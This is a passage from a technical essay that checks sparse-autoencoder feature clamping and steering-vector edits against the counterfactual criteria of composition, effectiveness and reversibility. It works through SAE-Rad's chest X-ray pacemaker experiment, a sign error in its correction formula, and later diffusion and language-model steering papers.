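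To label a feature, they gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports on the ten X-rays that activated the feature most and asked what the reports had in common. For the steering experiment, they looked through the most strongly activating X-rays themselves and picked feature 311, for pacemakers, and feature 162, for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

The edit is a clamp. With $a$ for the token and $z$ for its SAE code, as before, they write $\mathrm{do}(i, \beta;\, z)$ for the code with feature $i$ set to $\beta$, and decode it into an edited token:

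$$\tilde a_{i,\beta} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{do}(i, \beta;\, z) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Feature 311 was set to $\beta = 15$, a value found by trial and error, to add a pacemaker, and to 0 to remove it.

A diffusion model then generates the image. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image is left. Abdulaal and colleagues trained theirs to generate MIMIC-CXR images from the images' class tokens, so the token guides every step. The final image is 128 by 128 pixels, so each pixel covers about 3 mm of an adult's chest. Most pacemaker leads are thinner than that, so the image can show a pacemaker but barely show its leads.

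### Two rows of pictures

The results consist of a figure with one row per feature. Each row shows an original X-ray, the model's reconstruction of it, a version with the feature added, a version with the feature removed, and an image highlighting the difference. Abdulaal and colleagues call the experiment "qualitative". They give no scores for composition, reversibility or effectiveness, and do not state how many other images or features they tried.

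The choice to omit numbers applies to this one experiment. The paper reports scores for SAE-Rad's written reports on several scales. A radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports, ten each from SAE-Rad, a competing system and a simple baseline, without knowing which system had produced each report. The radiologist did not review any generated X-rays.

They conclude from the pictures that "our interpretations accurately reflect their impact on model behavior". The two successes show that a feature can have the effect its label suggests, but they are little evidence about the other 49,150 features, especially since a pacemaker and an enlarged heart are easy cases, each a single thing that one can point to. Another feature has the label "right sided intra-jugular lines in the presence of sternotomy wires", meaning a catheter in a neck vein of somebody whose breastbone surgeons have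 wired together after an operation. If we switch this feature on for a patient who never had the operation, it is unclear whether the picture should gain only the catheter or the wires as well. There is also a feature for X-rays of women with no visible disease. Such composite labels are to be expected, because the instructions to Claude recommended joining several elements with "and" where necessary. But they don't give the pseudo-oracle the definite attribute it needs to test effectiveness.

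### Three checks against three metrics

Abdulaal and colleagues name effectiveness, "composability" and reversibility as the focus of their experiment, and then list three things they tested. Matched up in that order, these compare with the original metrics as follows:

| Criterion | What Monteiro and colleagues measure | What Abdulaal and colleagues check |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether a pseudo-oracle finds the requested attribute in the altered image | Whether the edit changes the token accordingly |
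| Composition | How far an image moves under a null intervention | Whether only the targeted feature changes |
| Reversibility | How far an image is from the original after a change and its undoing | Whether the same feature can add and remove the concept |

As they state it, the effectiveness check cannot fail, because clamping a feature with direction $w_i$ moves the token by $(\beta - z_i)\,w_i$ whatever the feature's label. The pictures are a real test, but the pseudo-oracle is the reader, who judges them by eye. That may be good enough for a pacemaker, which is a bright metal box, but it is much less reliable for an enlarged heart, which radiologists usually judge by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest.

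Composition tests whether an image stays the same when nobody changes anything. Checking that only the targeted feature changes is also useful, but it is a separate test, and a generator can pass either one while failing the other. A decoder that blurs every image but otherwise adds exactly the pacemaker changes only its target, yet it fails composition because it blurs the image even under the null intervention. The faulty generator that enlarges the heart whenever it adds a pacemaker passes composition but changes more than its target. Monteiro and colleagues would count the enlarged heart as an effectiveness error, because a parent that should have stayed fixed changed, as the hue did when they changed a digit.

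The code passes this check automatically too, since a clamp by definition leaves the other 49,151 entries alone. We don't know whether the picture also changes in only one respect. We could find out by putting the new picture back through Rad-DINO and the SAE to see which features are now active. Abdulaal and colleagues don't do this, although they had everything they needed to test the running example. They could have switched on feature 311, drawn the X-ray, encoded it again, and checked feature 162, the one for an enlarged heart.

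The second picture in each row, a reconstruction of the original beside it, is the closest thing to a composition test. If the reconstruction was generated from the unedited token, its distance from the original is the composition error after one null intervention. The paper doesn't measure that distance.

Their reversibility test departs from the original metric in more than one way. They set the feature to 15, generate an image, set the feature to 0, and generate another. For a patient without a pacemaker, whose feature starts at 0, this returns the feature to its original value. But if a patient has a pacemaker and the feature starts at 6, the cycle runs from 6 to 15 to 0, and the final image lacks the patient's pacemaker. To undo the edit, they would have to set the feature back to 6.

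Even for the patient without a pacemaker, reversing the edit is easier than it should be. The counterfactual function of Monteiro and colleagues takes an image, so the reversal has to start from the edited image. If adding the pacemaker also bent the ribs, the second edit starts from the bent ribs, and the damage shows up in the score. Abdulaal and colleagues instead start from the edited token, which still contains everything the SAE captured about the original token. Setting the feature to 0 restores the original code exactly, and with the same random noise the diffusion model will generate exactly the image it would have generated before the edit, however badly it rendered the pacemaker in between.

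The last departure is the pair of images they compare. In the appendix, they define the difference image as $|\tilde I_{i,0} - \tilde I_{i,\beta}|$, which compares the "off" picture with the "on" picture, although in the figure's caption they describe it as comparing counterfactual and original images. To test reversibility, they would need to measure the distance between the returned picture and the original, which should be zero. The "on" and "off" pictures should differ, because only one of them has a pacemaker.

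The on/off comparison can, however, reveal the growing heart, which all three standard metrics miss. The heart's growth would appear in a difference image as a bright outline. But the difference image hides any error that the two pictures share. If both show another person's rib cage, the ribs cancel out and that part of the difference image is blank.

### The sign of the correction

Abdulaal and colleagues add a correction for the SAE's reconstruction error to the edited token before the diffusion model uses it. They define the correction as the reconstructed token minus the original, $\delta = \hat a - a$, which has the wrong sign.

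Suppose that one entry of the token is 10 and the SAE rebuilds it as 9. The correction is then $9 - 10 = -1$, and adding it to the rebuilt value gives 8. The error was 1 and is now 2. With the opposite sign the correction would be $+1$, and the entry would return to 10. In general, the printed formula gives

$$\tilde a_{i,\beta} + (\hat a - a) = a + 2(\hat a - a) + (\beta - z_i)\,w_i$$

whereas adding $a - \hat a$ would leave only $a + (\beta - z_i)\,w_i$, the original token plus the intended change.

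The SAE fails to reconstruct 15.7% of the variance in the tokens. The formula as printed would double this error, which would quadruple its variance to the equivalent of 63% of the tokens' variance. A null intervention would then give the diffusion model a token further from the original than the uncorrected reconstruction. The on and off tokens would contain the same doubled error and still differ by exactly $15\,w_i$, so the difference image could look reasonable even if both images had moved away from the patient's X-ray.

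The sign error may well be in the write-up and not in the code. The formula for the diffusion model's training loss, a few lines earlier, also contains an error, as it omits the noise from the noisy image that the network is supposed to receive. The published pictures don't show which sign the code used, and as of November 2025 the preprint had not been revised since its first version of 4 October 2024.

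Abdulaal and colleagues also don't state whether the on and off pictures started from the same random noise. They probably did, because different noise would make the pictures differ all over, and the difference image would not single out a pacemaker. But sharing the noise isn't abduction, because the noise has nothing to do with the patient. The diffusion model has to fill in whatever Rad-DINO's 768 numbers leave out about an image of 16,384 pixels, and those details don't come from the patient's X-ray. The on and off pictures may therefore have identical ribs that don't match the original.

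### What a scored version would involve

The missing scores would not take a new kind of experiment. MIMIC-CXR has an official test set, with 3,403 frontal X-rays, and the radiologists' reports would identify many of the patients who have pacemakers. (Abdulaal and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 90% of the collection without specifying whether they kept the official test images out, so one would have to check this or train it again.) With the sign corrected, the test would go like this:

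1. For composition, set feature 311 to the value it already has, draw the X-ray, encode the drawing with Rad-DINO and the SAE, and do the same again, up to ten times. Record the distance from the original after each pass.
2. For effectiveness, add a pacemaker to patients without one and remove it from patients who have one. Let a classifier judge whether the device is there, and measure the heart and a few other attributes that should have stayed the same.
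3. For reversibility, encode the altered drawing, return feature 311 to the patient's own original value, draw again, and record the distance from the original X-ray.

The first pass of the composition test would measure only the diffusion model, because a null intervention with the error restored leaves the token unchanged. Repeating the test without restoring the error would show how much the SAE loses. Both results need baselines like those of Monteiro and colleagues. In this test, the baselines would be the original X-ray, returned untouched, and an image generated from the token of another patient chosen at random.

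The classifier should not be built on Rad-DINO, since an image that fools Rad-DINO would then fool the classifier too. It should also not treat a large heart as a sign of a pacemaker, or it would score a generator higher for enlarging the heart. Resampling its training data would help prevent this, provided the collection includes enough patients who have both a pacemaker and a normal-sized heart.

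We can't tell whether feature 311 reaches 15 on ordinary pacemaker X-rays, because Abdulaal and colleagues don't give its range. Their SAE also doesn't fix the lengths of the directions $w_i$, so a value of 15 steers more strongly for some features than for others. A scored test should therefore use several values, including those that the feature reaches on real X-rays, and report all three criteria for each.

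Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray and then putting it back is a reversibility test that is unfair even to a perfect method, because the removal also erases the evidence of the device's exact position and model. No method could restore those details from the altered picture. Joe's exam with a maximum score has the same problem. Adding a pacemaker and then removing it is a better test, because the device covers only a small patch of the chest.

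### Later systems that edit features and draw the result

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) also uses the on/off design on chest X-rays. Its method trains a linear classifier on an autoencoder's compressed representations to separate images with a diagnosis, such as cardiomegaly, from images without it. The direction that separates the two groups serves as the steering vector. The method adds this vector to a patient's representation to exaggerate the condition, subtracts it to reduce the condition, generates an image from each result and takes the difference between the two. The comparison doesn't include the original X-ray. Because the vector comes from diagnostic labels, it will also include anything else that tends to accompany the diagnosis.

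DiDAE is more closely related to SAE-Rad. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced it to find out what image classifiers rely on. A classifier for blond hair may actually detect women, if nearly all the blond people in its training data were women. DiDAE takes a general-purpose image network's representation of an image, changes it along one direction from a dictionary, and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. Later that year, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended DiDAE to accept SAE features as directions.

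| | Abdulaal and colleagues | Bender and Morik | Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the feature | 15 or 0 | The old value with its sign reversed | The highest or lowest value among real images |
| Noise for the drawing | Random | Recovered from the original image, with some loss | Recovered from the original image, exactly in the main experiments |
| Encodes the drawing again | No | No | Yes, when ranking features |

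The extended version avoids most of the problems with SAE-Rad. It adds the change $(\beta - z_i)\,w_i$ directly to the original representation, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't enter the calculation and a sign error can't arise. It keeps the feature's value within the range found in real images instead of using an arbitrary 15, although this doesn't limit the edited vector as a whole. Bender and colleagues also derive the noise from the original image. They work backwards to find a noise value for each drawing step, so that together the values reproduce the image exactly when the representation is unchanged. They then use the same values to draw an image from the edited representation, so the noise can carry over the pose, layout and texture.

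Neither paper's main measurements include composition, reversibility or effectiveness. Composition would be perfect by construction in the extended version but not in the first, because Bender and Morik's way of recovering the noise may, as they acknowledge, smooth the image and lose detail.

Bender and Morik's flip rate resembles a measure of effectiveness, but it relies on a classifier that can share the errors of the one under study. It is the proportion of edited images that change the predictions of both the classifier under study and a second classifier, which they call an oracle. They train the oracle to imitate the first classifier. If the first classifies men as dark-haired, the oracle will have learned to do the same, and an edit that turns a blond woman into a blond man can count as a success. To measure effectiveness, a pseudo-oracle would have to classify images by the hair itself.

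Encoding the drawing again matters because an edit that looks effective on the vector can easily fail to reach the picture. Bender and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, in which they had planted a shortcut, the jet of water that fireboats spray. They first used a linear stand-in for the classifier to predict which edits would change its classification. For the water-jet feature, it predicted 444 changes. Once they had drawn the pictures, the real classifier changed its classification on 109, and in 92 of those the re-encoded picture confirmed that the feature had moved in the intended direction. Another feature, which an automatic labelling method had named "hertfordshire", went from 309 predicted changes to 4 confirmed ones. SAE-Rad's check on the token would not reveal such failures. Bender and colleagues' confirmation is still a weak test, because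 it requires only that the feature move in the right direction, not that it reach its target value, and it relies on the same encoder that supplied the feature.

Labels did no better. For a classifier of railway cars, the feature named "bin" changed the body of the car, and the feature named "tracks" produced a central view down a receding track, often with no car left in the picture. Claude's labels for SAE-Rad may be more accurate, but they are also based on the images that activate a feature most.

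Setting a feature to zero may also fail to remove the concept. To stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, Bender and colleagues either deleted the shortcut's direction from the representation or retrained the classifier on edited pictures. For faces, deletion eliminated 22.6% of the classifier's remaining errors, and retraining eliminated 70.6%. They attribute the difference to the image network storing the same concept along several directions, so that the others remain when one is deleted. If Rad-DINO does the same with pacemakers, an X-ray generated with feature 311 set to zero could still show a pacemaker.

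Bender and colleagues regard this share of errors, which they call Gain, as their most trustworthy measure because they compute it on real, unedited images. An edit that exploits a quirk of the classifiers can raise the flip rate, but a classifier learns nothing useful from it. On photographs of faces, DiDAE's Gain was 35.5%, against 23.4% for the best competing method. On microscope slides of tissue, where the directions came from an SAE, it was 35.0%, with a wide margin of error. These results are good evidence that the pictures are useful for training, but not that they are counterfactuals of particular images. If a generator replaced a blond woman with an unrelated blond man, the classifier would still learn much the same thing, that hair colour and sex are different.

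DiDAE's edits sometimes replace the subject when the photographs are varied. Bender and colleagues report that changing the "tracks" feature often recomposed the entire scene instead of adding rails to it. They suspect that pictures of everyday objects, unlike faces, fall into many separate clusters and that the diffusion model has to jump between them, but they haven't tested this. DiDAE still returns the original photograph exactly under a null intervention, so it would score perfectly on composition.

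## Composition: steering that should change nothing

Composition requires that a null intervention, which sets a variable to the value it already has, change nothing. We know a digit's colour before we edit the picture, but whether we know the value of a concept in a network's activations depends on how we steer.

### What counts as a null edit

Clamping a feature to the value it already has is a null intervention. If the feature's value is 3.2, clamping it to 3.2 leaves the activation exactly as it was, provided we add the reconstruction error back. In a text, the value usually differs from word to word, so the clamp has to match it at each word. Holding the feature at 3.2 throughout would change the activation wherever the value had been higher or lower.

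Some methods clamp features but almost never apply a null intervention. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of steering language models towards topics such as coffee or yoga. With an SAE, they set the chosen feature to $\alpha$ times the value of the strongest active feature, with $\alpha$ from 1 to 6. This left the feature unchanged only if $\alpha = 1$ and the feature was already the strongest. Even then, the activation changed because they decoded without adding back the reconstruction error.

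Adding a vector leaves the activation unchanged, so that $a + \alpha v = a$, only if $\alpha = 0$. Every vector passes the composition test at $\alpha = 0$, including a random one. The problem is that the formula, unlike a counterfactual function, does not take the concept's current value as an input.

A more informative test would apply the usual coefficient to inputs that already have the attribute. If the intervention is "make this text about weddings", a text about weddings should come out unchanged. A wedding vector strong enough to change the topic of other texts will probably change this one too. The vector could instead mean "more about weddings", in which case the edit isn't null, but then we need a scale for how much a text is about weddings, and a value on it before and after the edit.

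Projecting out a direction leaves an activation unchanged if its component along that direction is already zero, so projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. But a zero component need not mean that the concept is absent. If harmless requests typically have a component of −2 along a "harm" direction and harmful ones have 2, projection moves the harmless requests to zero, which is closer to the harmful ones.

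### One activation, two faulty SAEs

For example, two SAEs could each reconstruct the activation $a = (3, 4)$ with a small error. The first has one feature per coordinate, but the training penalty on large values makes each feature 0.2 too low, so $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i - 0.2)$ and $\hat a = (2.8, 3.8)$. The second has a feature for the first coordinate only. It reconstructs that coordinate exactly and sets the other to its training-data average of 3.6, so $\hat a = (3, 3.6)$.

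Now clamp the first feature to its own value, decode, and repeat. The distance from $(3, 4)$, averaged over the two coordinates, is:

| SAE | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Values too low, error not restored | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Missing feature, error not restored | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Either one, error restored | 0 | 0 |

The two SAEs look equally good after one pass. Ten passes reduce the first SAE's output to $(1, 2)$, just as repeated null interventions gradually erased the handwriting in the digit experiments. The second SAE introduces all its error on the first pass, but that doesn't make it better, because it sets the second coordinate of every activation to 3.6. For $(3, 9)$, the distance would already be 2.7 after the first pass, so we need to average over many inputs as well as repeat the edit.

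Even an SAE with random features passes the composition test when we restore the error, so we have to leave the error out if we want to learn about the SAE from the composition score. The restored error can also contain part of the concept we are trying to edit.

### How much reconstruction changes a language model

Later layers may ignore one error in an activation and amplify another, so the distance that matters is between outputs. A language model's output at each position is a set of probabilities for the next word. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE for several language models, measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over positions:

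$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability distribution and $q$ is its distribution after the reconstruction replaces the activation. The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, so it can serve directly as a composition distance.

Researchers more often report the change in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next word. This can miss a failure of composition. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to the actual next word and 0.4 and 0.1 to two others, and the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. The cross-entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence is $0.3 \log 4 \approx 0.42$. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports both measures, each on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result of replacing the activation with zeros.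 Replacing it with zeros does so much damage that a noticeable change can still score near 1.

A null edit can even improve the cross-entropy. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE method that covers a whole model and selects which layer to use. The model predicted the next word better with the SAE's reconstruction written back in than with its original activations. This improvement is still a composition failure, because a null edit should change nothing.

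Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, with SAE reconstructions. Even in their best result, which used a modified kind of SAE and had each one encode activations from an unmodified run, cross-entropy rose from 2.260 to 2.398. This makes the actual next word about 13% less probable at a typical position. The drop is small for a single word, but a text of a few hundred words has many chances to turn out differently.

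Bhalla and colleagues measured the error in the activations when no feature was edited, as a fraction of the activation's length. It was 0.38 for Gemma2-2b and 1.64 for GPT2-small. An SAE that returned only zeros would score 1, so the GPT-2 SAE did worse than zeros on this measure. Even so, another language model generally rated the resulting texts about as coherent as normal outputs. These ratings aren't evidence of composition, because a coherent text can still differ from the one the model would normally have produced.

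The usual figure for an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains, is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few enormous entries in the activations can make a single direction account for almost all the variance. If that direction's share is $w$ and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

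$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 0.999. Their SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output, which resembles restoring the reconstruction error for that direction only. At the same number of active features, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

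A small composition distance doesn't show that the features mean anything either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. The partly random versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and a version whose random directions could shift slightly during training matched and sometimes beat the fully trained SAEs.

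### Why an evaluation of guided diffusion left composition out

Image generators have their own version of the fixed coefficient. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, make counterfactual images with a diffusion model. They run the drawing process backwards from the original image, using its original attributes, to recover the noise. Then they run it forwards with the altered attributes. At each forward step, the network predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the attributes ($\epsilon_c$) and once without ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and guidance combines the predictions:

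$$\epsilon = (1 - \omega)\,\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,\epsilon_c = \epsilon_c + (\omega - 1)(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $\omega = 1$ there is no guidance, and a larger $\omega$ exaggerates the attributes' contribution. For example, if the predictions for a pixel are 10 with the attributes and 8 without, $\omega = 2.5$ gives 13. The form on the right has the same structure as the steering formula, a vector plus a coefficient times a difference between two conditions, except that the network recomputes the difference at every step.

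Under a null intervention without guidance, the forward run retraces the backward one and returns roughly the original image. With guidance, the forward run follows a different path, and a smiling person will probably end up with a broader smile even though the intervention changed no attribute.

Xia and colleagues' method gives one guidance weight to the attributes that an intervention affects and another to those that should stay fixed. They report effectiveness and reversibility but not composition, which they call ill-defined here. Without guidance, their method is the same as the standard one. They argue that with guidance, it is unclear which attributes count as affected when nothing changes, and that if all count as fixed, with a weight of 1, guidance is off again.

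"Ill-defined" seems too strong. The objection applies to a null intervention on all attributes at once, but we could test one attribute at a time. Setting "smiling" to "yes" for a smiling person puts smiling in the affected group and everything else in the fixed group, just as it would for someone who isn't smiling. The standard method has only one weight and doesn't need the groups. The result would depend on $\omega$, but so do the reported scores.

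Some of their results already come close to a composition test. When they change a patient's sex on a chest X-ray, race and disease should stay the same, so the edit is a null intervention on those attributes. Standard guidance, which uses a single fixed strength, exaggerated such unchanged attributes. A classifier recognised them more easily, with AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups) rising by 10.7 points. With separate weights, the increase was 0.6 points.

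Steering with a fixed coefficient has the same problem and the same solution. The test is trivial at zero strength. At any other strength, we have to decide what the edit should do to an input that already has the attribute. If it should do nothing, any change is a composition error that we can measure.

### Does the order of edits matter?

Changing two attributes allows stricter tests. Monteiro and colleagues prove that partial interventions commute, meaning their order makes no difference. If the image is $g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}_1, \mathrm{pa}_2)$, changing the first parent gives $g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}_1^*, \mathrm{pa}_2)$, and then changing the second gives $g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}_1^*, \mathrm{pa}_2^*)$. Starting with the second parent gives the same final result. If Joe's homework goes from 1 to 2 and his time in the programme from 0.5 to 1, his score is 2.25 in either order. The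 proof assumes that the first edit preserves the noise, so the exam with a maximum score can fail this test too.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, suggest a test of path independence, in which going through an intermediate set of parents should give the same result as going directly:

$$f\big(f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}'), \mathrm{pa}', \mathrm{pa}''\big) = f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}'')$$

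They also suggest comparing the result of making edits one by one with the result of making them all at once. If the final parents $\mathrm{pa}''$ are the original ones, the sequential edits form a round trip and the simultaneous edit is a null intervention, so a method that passes both this test and ordinary composition is also reversible.

A generator can pass, however, and still produce incorrect counterfactuals. Any exactly invertible generator is path independent, because each new edit begins by recovering the same noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each individual is an ellipse and the observation is a point on it. The counterfactual is where that point would have been at another angle, so the true answer is known. An invertible model trained on data in which the angle was independent of the ellipse's shape had an average error of 607%.

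### Combining edits at one layer

Adding steering vectors passes both tests at the level of activations, since $a + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$ is the same in any order. Projection doesn't, unless the directions are at right angles. Take the activation $(5, 5)$ and remove the directions $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove $u_1$, then $u_2$ | (−2.4, 1.8) |
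| Remove $u_2$, then $u_1$ | (0, −0.6) |
| Subtract both amounts, as measured on the original | (−4.2, −0.6) |
| Remove everything that either direction covers | (0, 0) |

Only the last procedure removes both directions. The third subtracts their shared part twice. Adding vectors also counts the shared part twice, but changing the order won't reveal it. If the "polite" and "formal" vectors overlap, adding both in either order makes the text more formal than adding the formal vector alone.

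Xia and colleagues state a condition under which adding is correct. Their method sums one difference per group of attributes, each with its own weight:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \sum_m \omega_m\,(\epsilon_m - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the prediction given only group $m$. They derive this on the assumption that the groups are independent given the partly drawn picture, and advise keeping strongly entangled attributes in one group. In one experiment they changed smiling, sex and age together, each with its own adjustable strength. The derivation doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose steering vectors are not estimates of how a probability changes, but the worry about counting shared content twice does.

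Clamping two SAE features in the same code also gives the same activation in either order. If we encode the activation again between the clamps, the order may matter, because moving along one feature's direction can change the other feature's value. Delisle and Tan found features that depend on one another. Their SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction from dozens of features, each pointing partly elsewhere, and the stray parts cancelled out. Switching off one of these features damaged the model's predictions mainly by disrupting this cancellation. In four models, removing just the stray parts of the most important features caused 88–100% of the damage. The effect of switching off one such feature therefore probably depends on which of the others are still on.

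### Combining edits at different layers

Order isn't an issue when fixed vectors are added at layers 10 and 20, because the network always reaches layer 10 first and the second vector is the same whatever activations reach layer 20. With a clamp at layer 20, it matters whether the clamped value comes from before or after the first edit. Suppose a feature there was at 4 in the original run and at 6 after an edit at layer 10. Setting it to 6 is the null intervention, just as forcing Joe's homework to 1.25 was after his extra time in the programme. Setting it to 4 blocks part of the first edit's effect, which can be useful but doesn't test composition.

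Poduval and colleagues' experiment is a composition test at several layers, since they replaced activations with reconstructions and edited no features. When they ran the replacements in order, so that each SAE received activations already altered by the ones before it, they compared the joint damage with the sum of the damage from each layer alone:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

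Here $\Delta_S$ is the rise in cross-entropy from replacing the set of layers $S$. For ordinary SAEs this "overinteraction" was strongly negative, especially when few features were active, so the joint damage was much smaller than the sum of the separate damages. This is probably because the layers carry much the same information forward, so a detail lost at layer 6 can't be lost again at layer 12.

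To fix this, they used a linear formula to predict each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer's, and trained the SAE only on what the formula missed. This brought overinteraction much closer to zero, except with the fewest active features. With 160 or more active features, it also preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs, although it explained less of the variance in the activations.

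The causal axioms permit overinteraction, because they allow two causes to have a joint effect quite unlike the sum of their separate ones. But it means that testing edits one at a time, as most evaluations of steering do, may be a poor guide to their combined effect.

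## Reversibility: undoing a steering edit

If the mechanism is invertible, changing an attribute and then changing it back should return the original. With an image generator, the reverse edit starts from the finished image. With steering, a researcher can undo the edit on the activation before the remaining layers run, rerun the original input with the opposite edit, or feed the steered output back in as a new input and steer it the other way. All of these could be called reversing an edit, but only the last, which starts from the finished output, resembles the test that Monteiro and colleagues proposed.

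### Undoing the edit at the same layer

For an added vector, the undoing is one line of algebra:

$$(a + \alpha v) - \alpha v = a$$

This is exact, apart from rounding, for every vector, including a random one, so we can't use it to test whether $v$ has anything to do with honesty or weddings.

A clamp with the reconstruction error restored moves the activation by $(\beta - z_i)\,w_i$, so undoing it requires the old value $z_i$. The edited code doesn't contain that value, because a feature clamped to 6 has the value 6 whether it started at 3 or at 1.

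Knowing the feature's old value isn't quite enough to undo a clamp if we encode the edited activation again first. An SAE encodes a feature with one set of weights and decodes it with another, and the two may not match. Suppose moving one unit along $w_i$ raises the encoded value by only 0.9. Clamping the feature from 3 to 6 adds $3w_i$, but the encoded value is then 5.7. Clamping it back to 3 subtracts only $2.7w_i$, which leaves $0.3w_i$ behind. It is safer to store the amount added and subtract that.

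Projection has no inverse at all. Take the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and two activations that differ only along it:

| Edit | (10, 5) becomes | (7, 1) becomes | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $2u$ | (11.2, 6.6) | (8.2, 2.6) | The vector and its coefficient |
| Clamp the component along $u$ to 10 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | The old component |
| Project out $u$ | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | The old component |

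No function can send (4, −3) back to both starting points. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that projection can also be written as an addition whose coefficient depends on the activation. If we saved that coefficient (−10 for one activation and −5 for the other), we could undo the projection, but we can't recover the coefficient from the edited activation alone.

Some newer methods lose information less obviously. COAST, which Zhu and Zhu also test, rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction while keeping its length. Rotating every activation by the same amount would be reversible, but COAST isn't, because activations that start at different angles can end up identical. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and both become (4.8, 1.4) if the steering direction is the first axis and the target cosine is 0.96.

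Switching off a steering vector halfway through a language model's reply doesn't return the model to where it would have been without steering, because later tokens draw on the altered activations and the words already written stay in the context. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short stretch of text, starting at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or word fragment). Across four models and five tasks, steering even that single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. It could still affect how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. To undo the edit, we would have to restore the altered activations and generate the reply again from the point where the edit began.

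SAE-Rad checked reversibility with this kind of same-layer test. The test can catch a bug in the code, but it can't show that a steering vector represents the wrong thing.

### Running the opposite edit from the start

Running the same input once with $\alpha$ and once with $-\alpha$ tests whether the vector increases the concept in one direction and decreases it in the other. It doesn't test whether an edit can be undone, because neither run starts from the other's output.

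The opposite of praise is criticism, but some concepts, such as weddings, have no opposite and can only be removed from a text. SAE feature values also can't go below zero, but steering vectors can push in a feature's negative direction. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) compared feature activations on the two sides of the contrasting prompts and found that each vector worked partly by pushing against about 50 features. An SAE's code for the vector can't represent these negative contributions. Setting a feature to zero is therefore a different edit from subtracting its direction, which has no natural stopping point.

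Even when a concept has two opposite ends, steering often moves a model more easily toward one than the other. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites earlier work that found this asymmetry.

The same 2025 study also reviews adaptive methods, which try to compensate by adjusting the steering strength for each input. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which steering moved almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour.

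A steering vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on inputs in general. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for single attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They covered three models and five concepts, tried more than 40 positive and negative strengths on each promising head, and discarded strengths at which the answers broke down. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

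Such a vector still controls the concept, but in the opposite direction to its label. To find these vectors without generating any text, Torop and colleagues checked whether steering one head pushed later heads towards the concept or away from it. This check gave the right sign for 82% of 90 vectors. When they used it to decide which heads' vectors to flip in an established method that steers many heads at once, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments. However, they had picked the 90 vectors for their strong and consistent effects, and flipping the sign is most likely to help with vectors like these.

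### When both signs push the same way

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a reason why flipping the sign may not help. Let $L$ be a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer in the desired way. In simplified form, steering changes it by

$$L(a + \alpha v) - L(a) \approx \alpha\, g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

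where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the first term but leaves the second alone, because $\alpha$ is squared. Suppose the two terms come to $-2\alpha + 3\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss falls by 0.25, as intended. At $\alpha = 1$ it rises by 1, and at $\alpha = -1$ it rises by 5, so both signs make the desired behaviour less likely.

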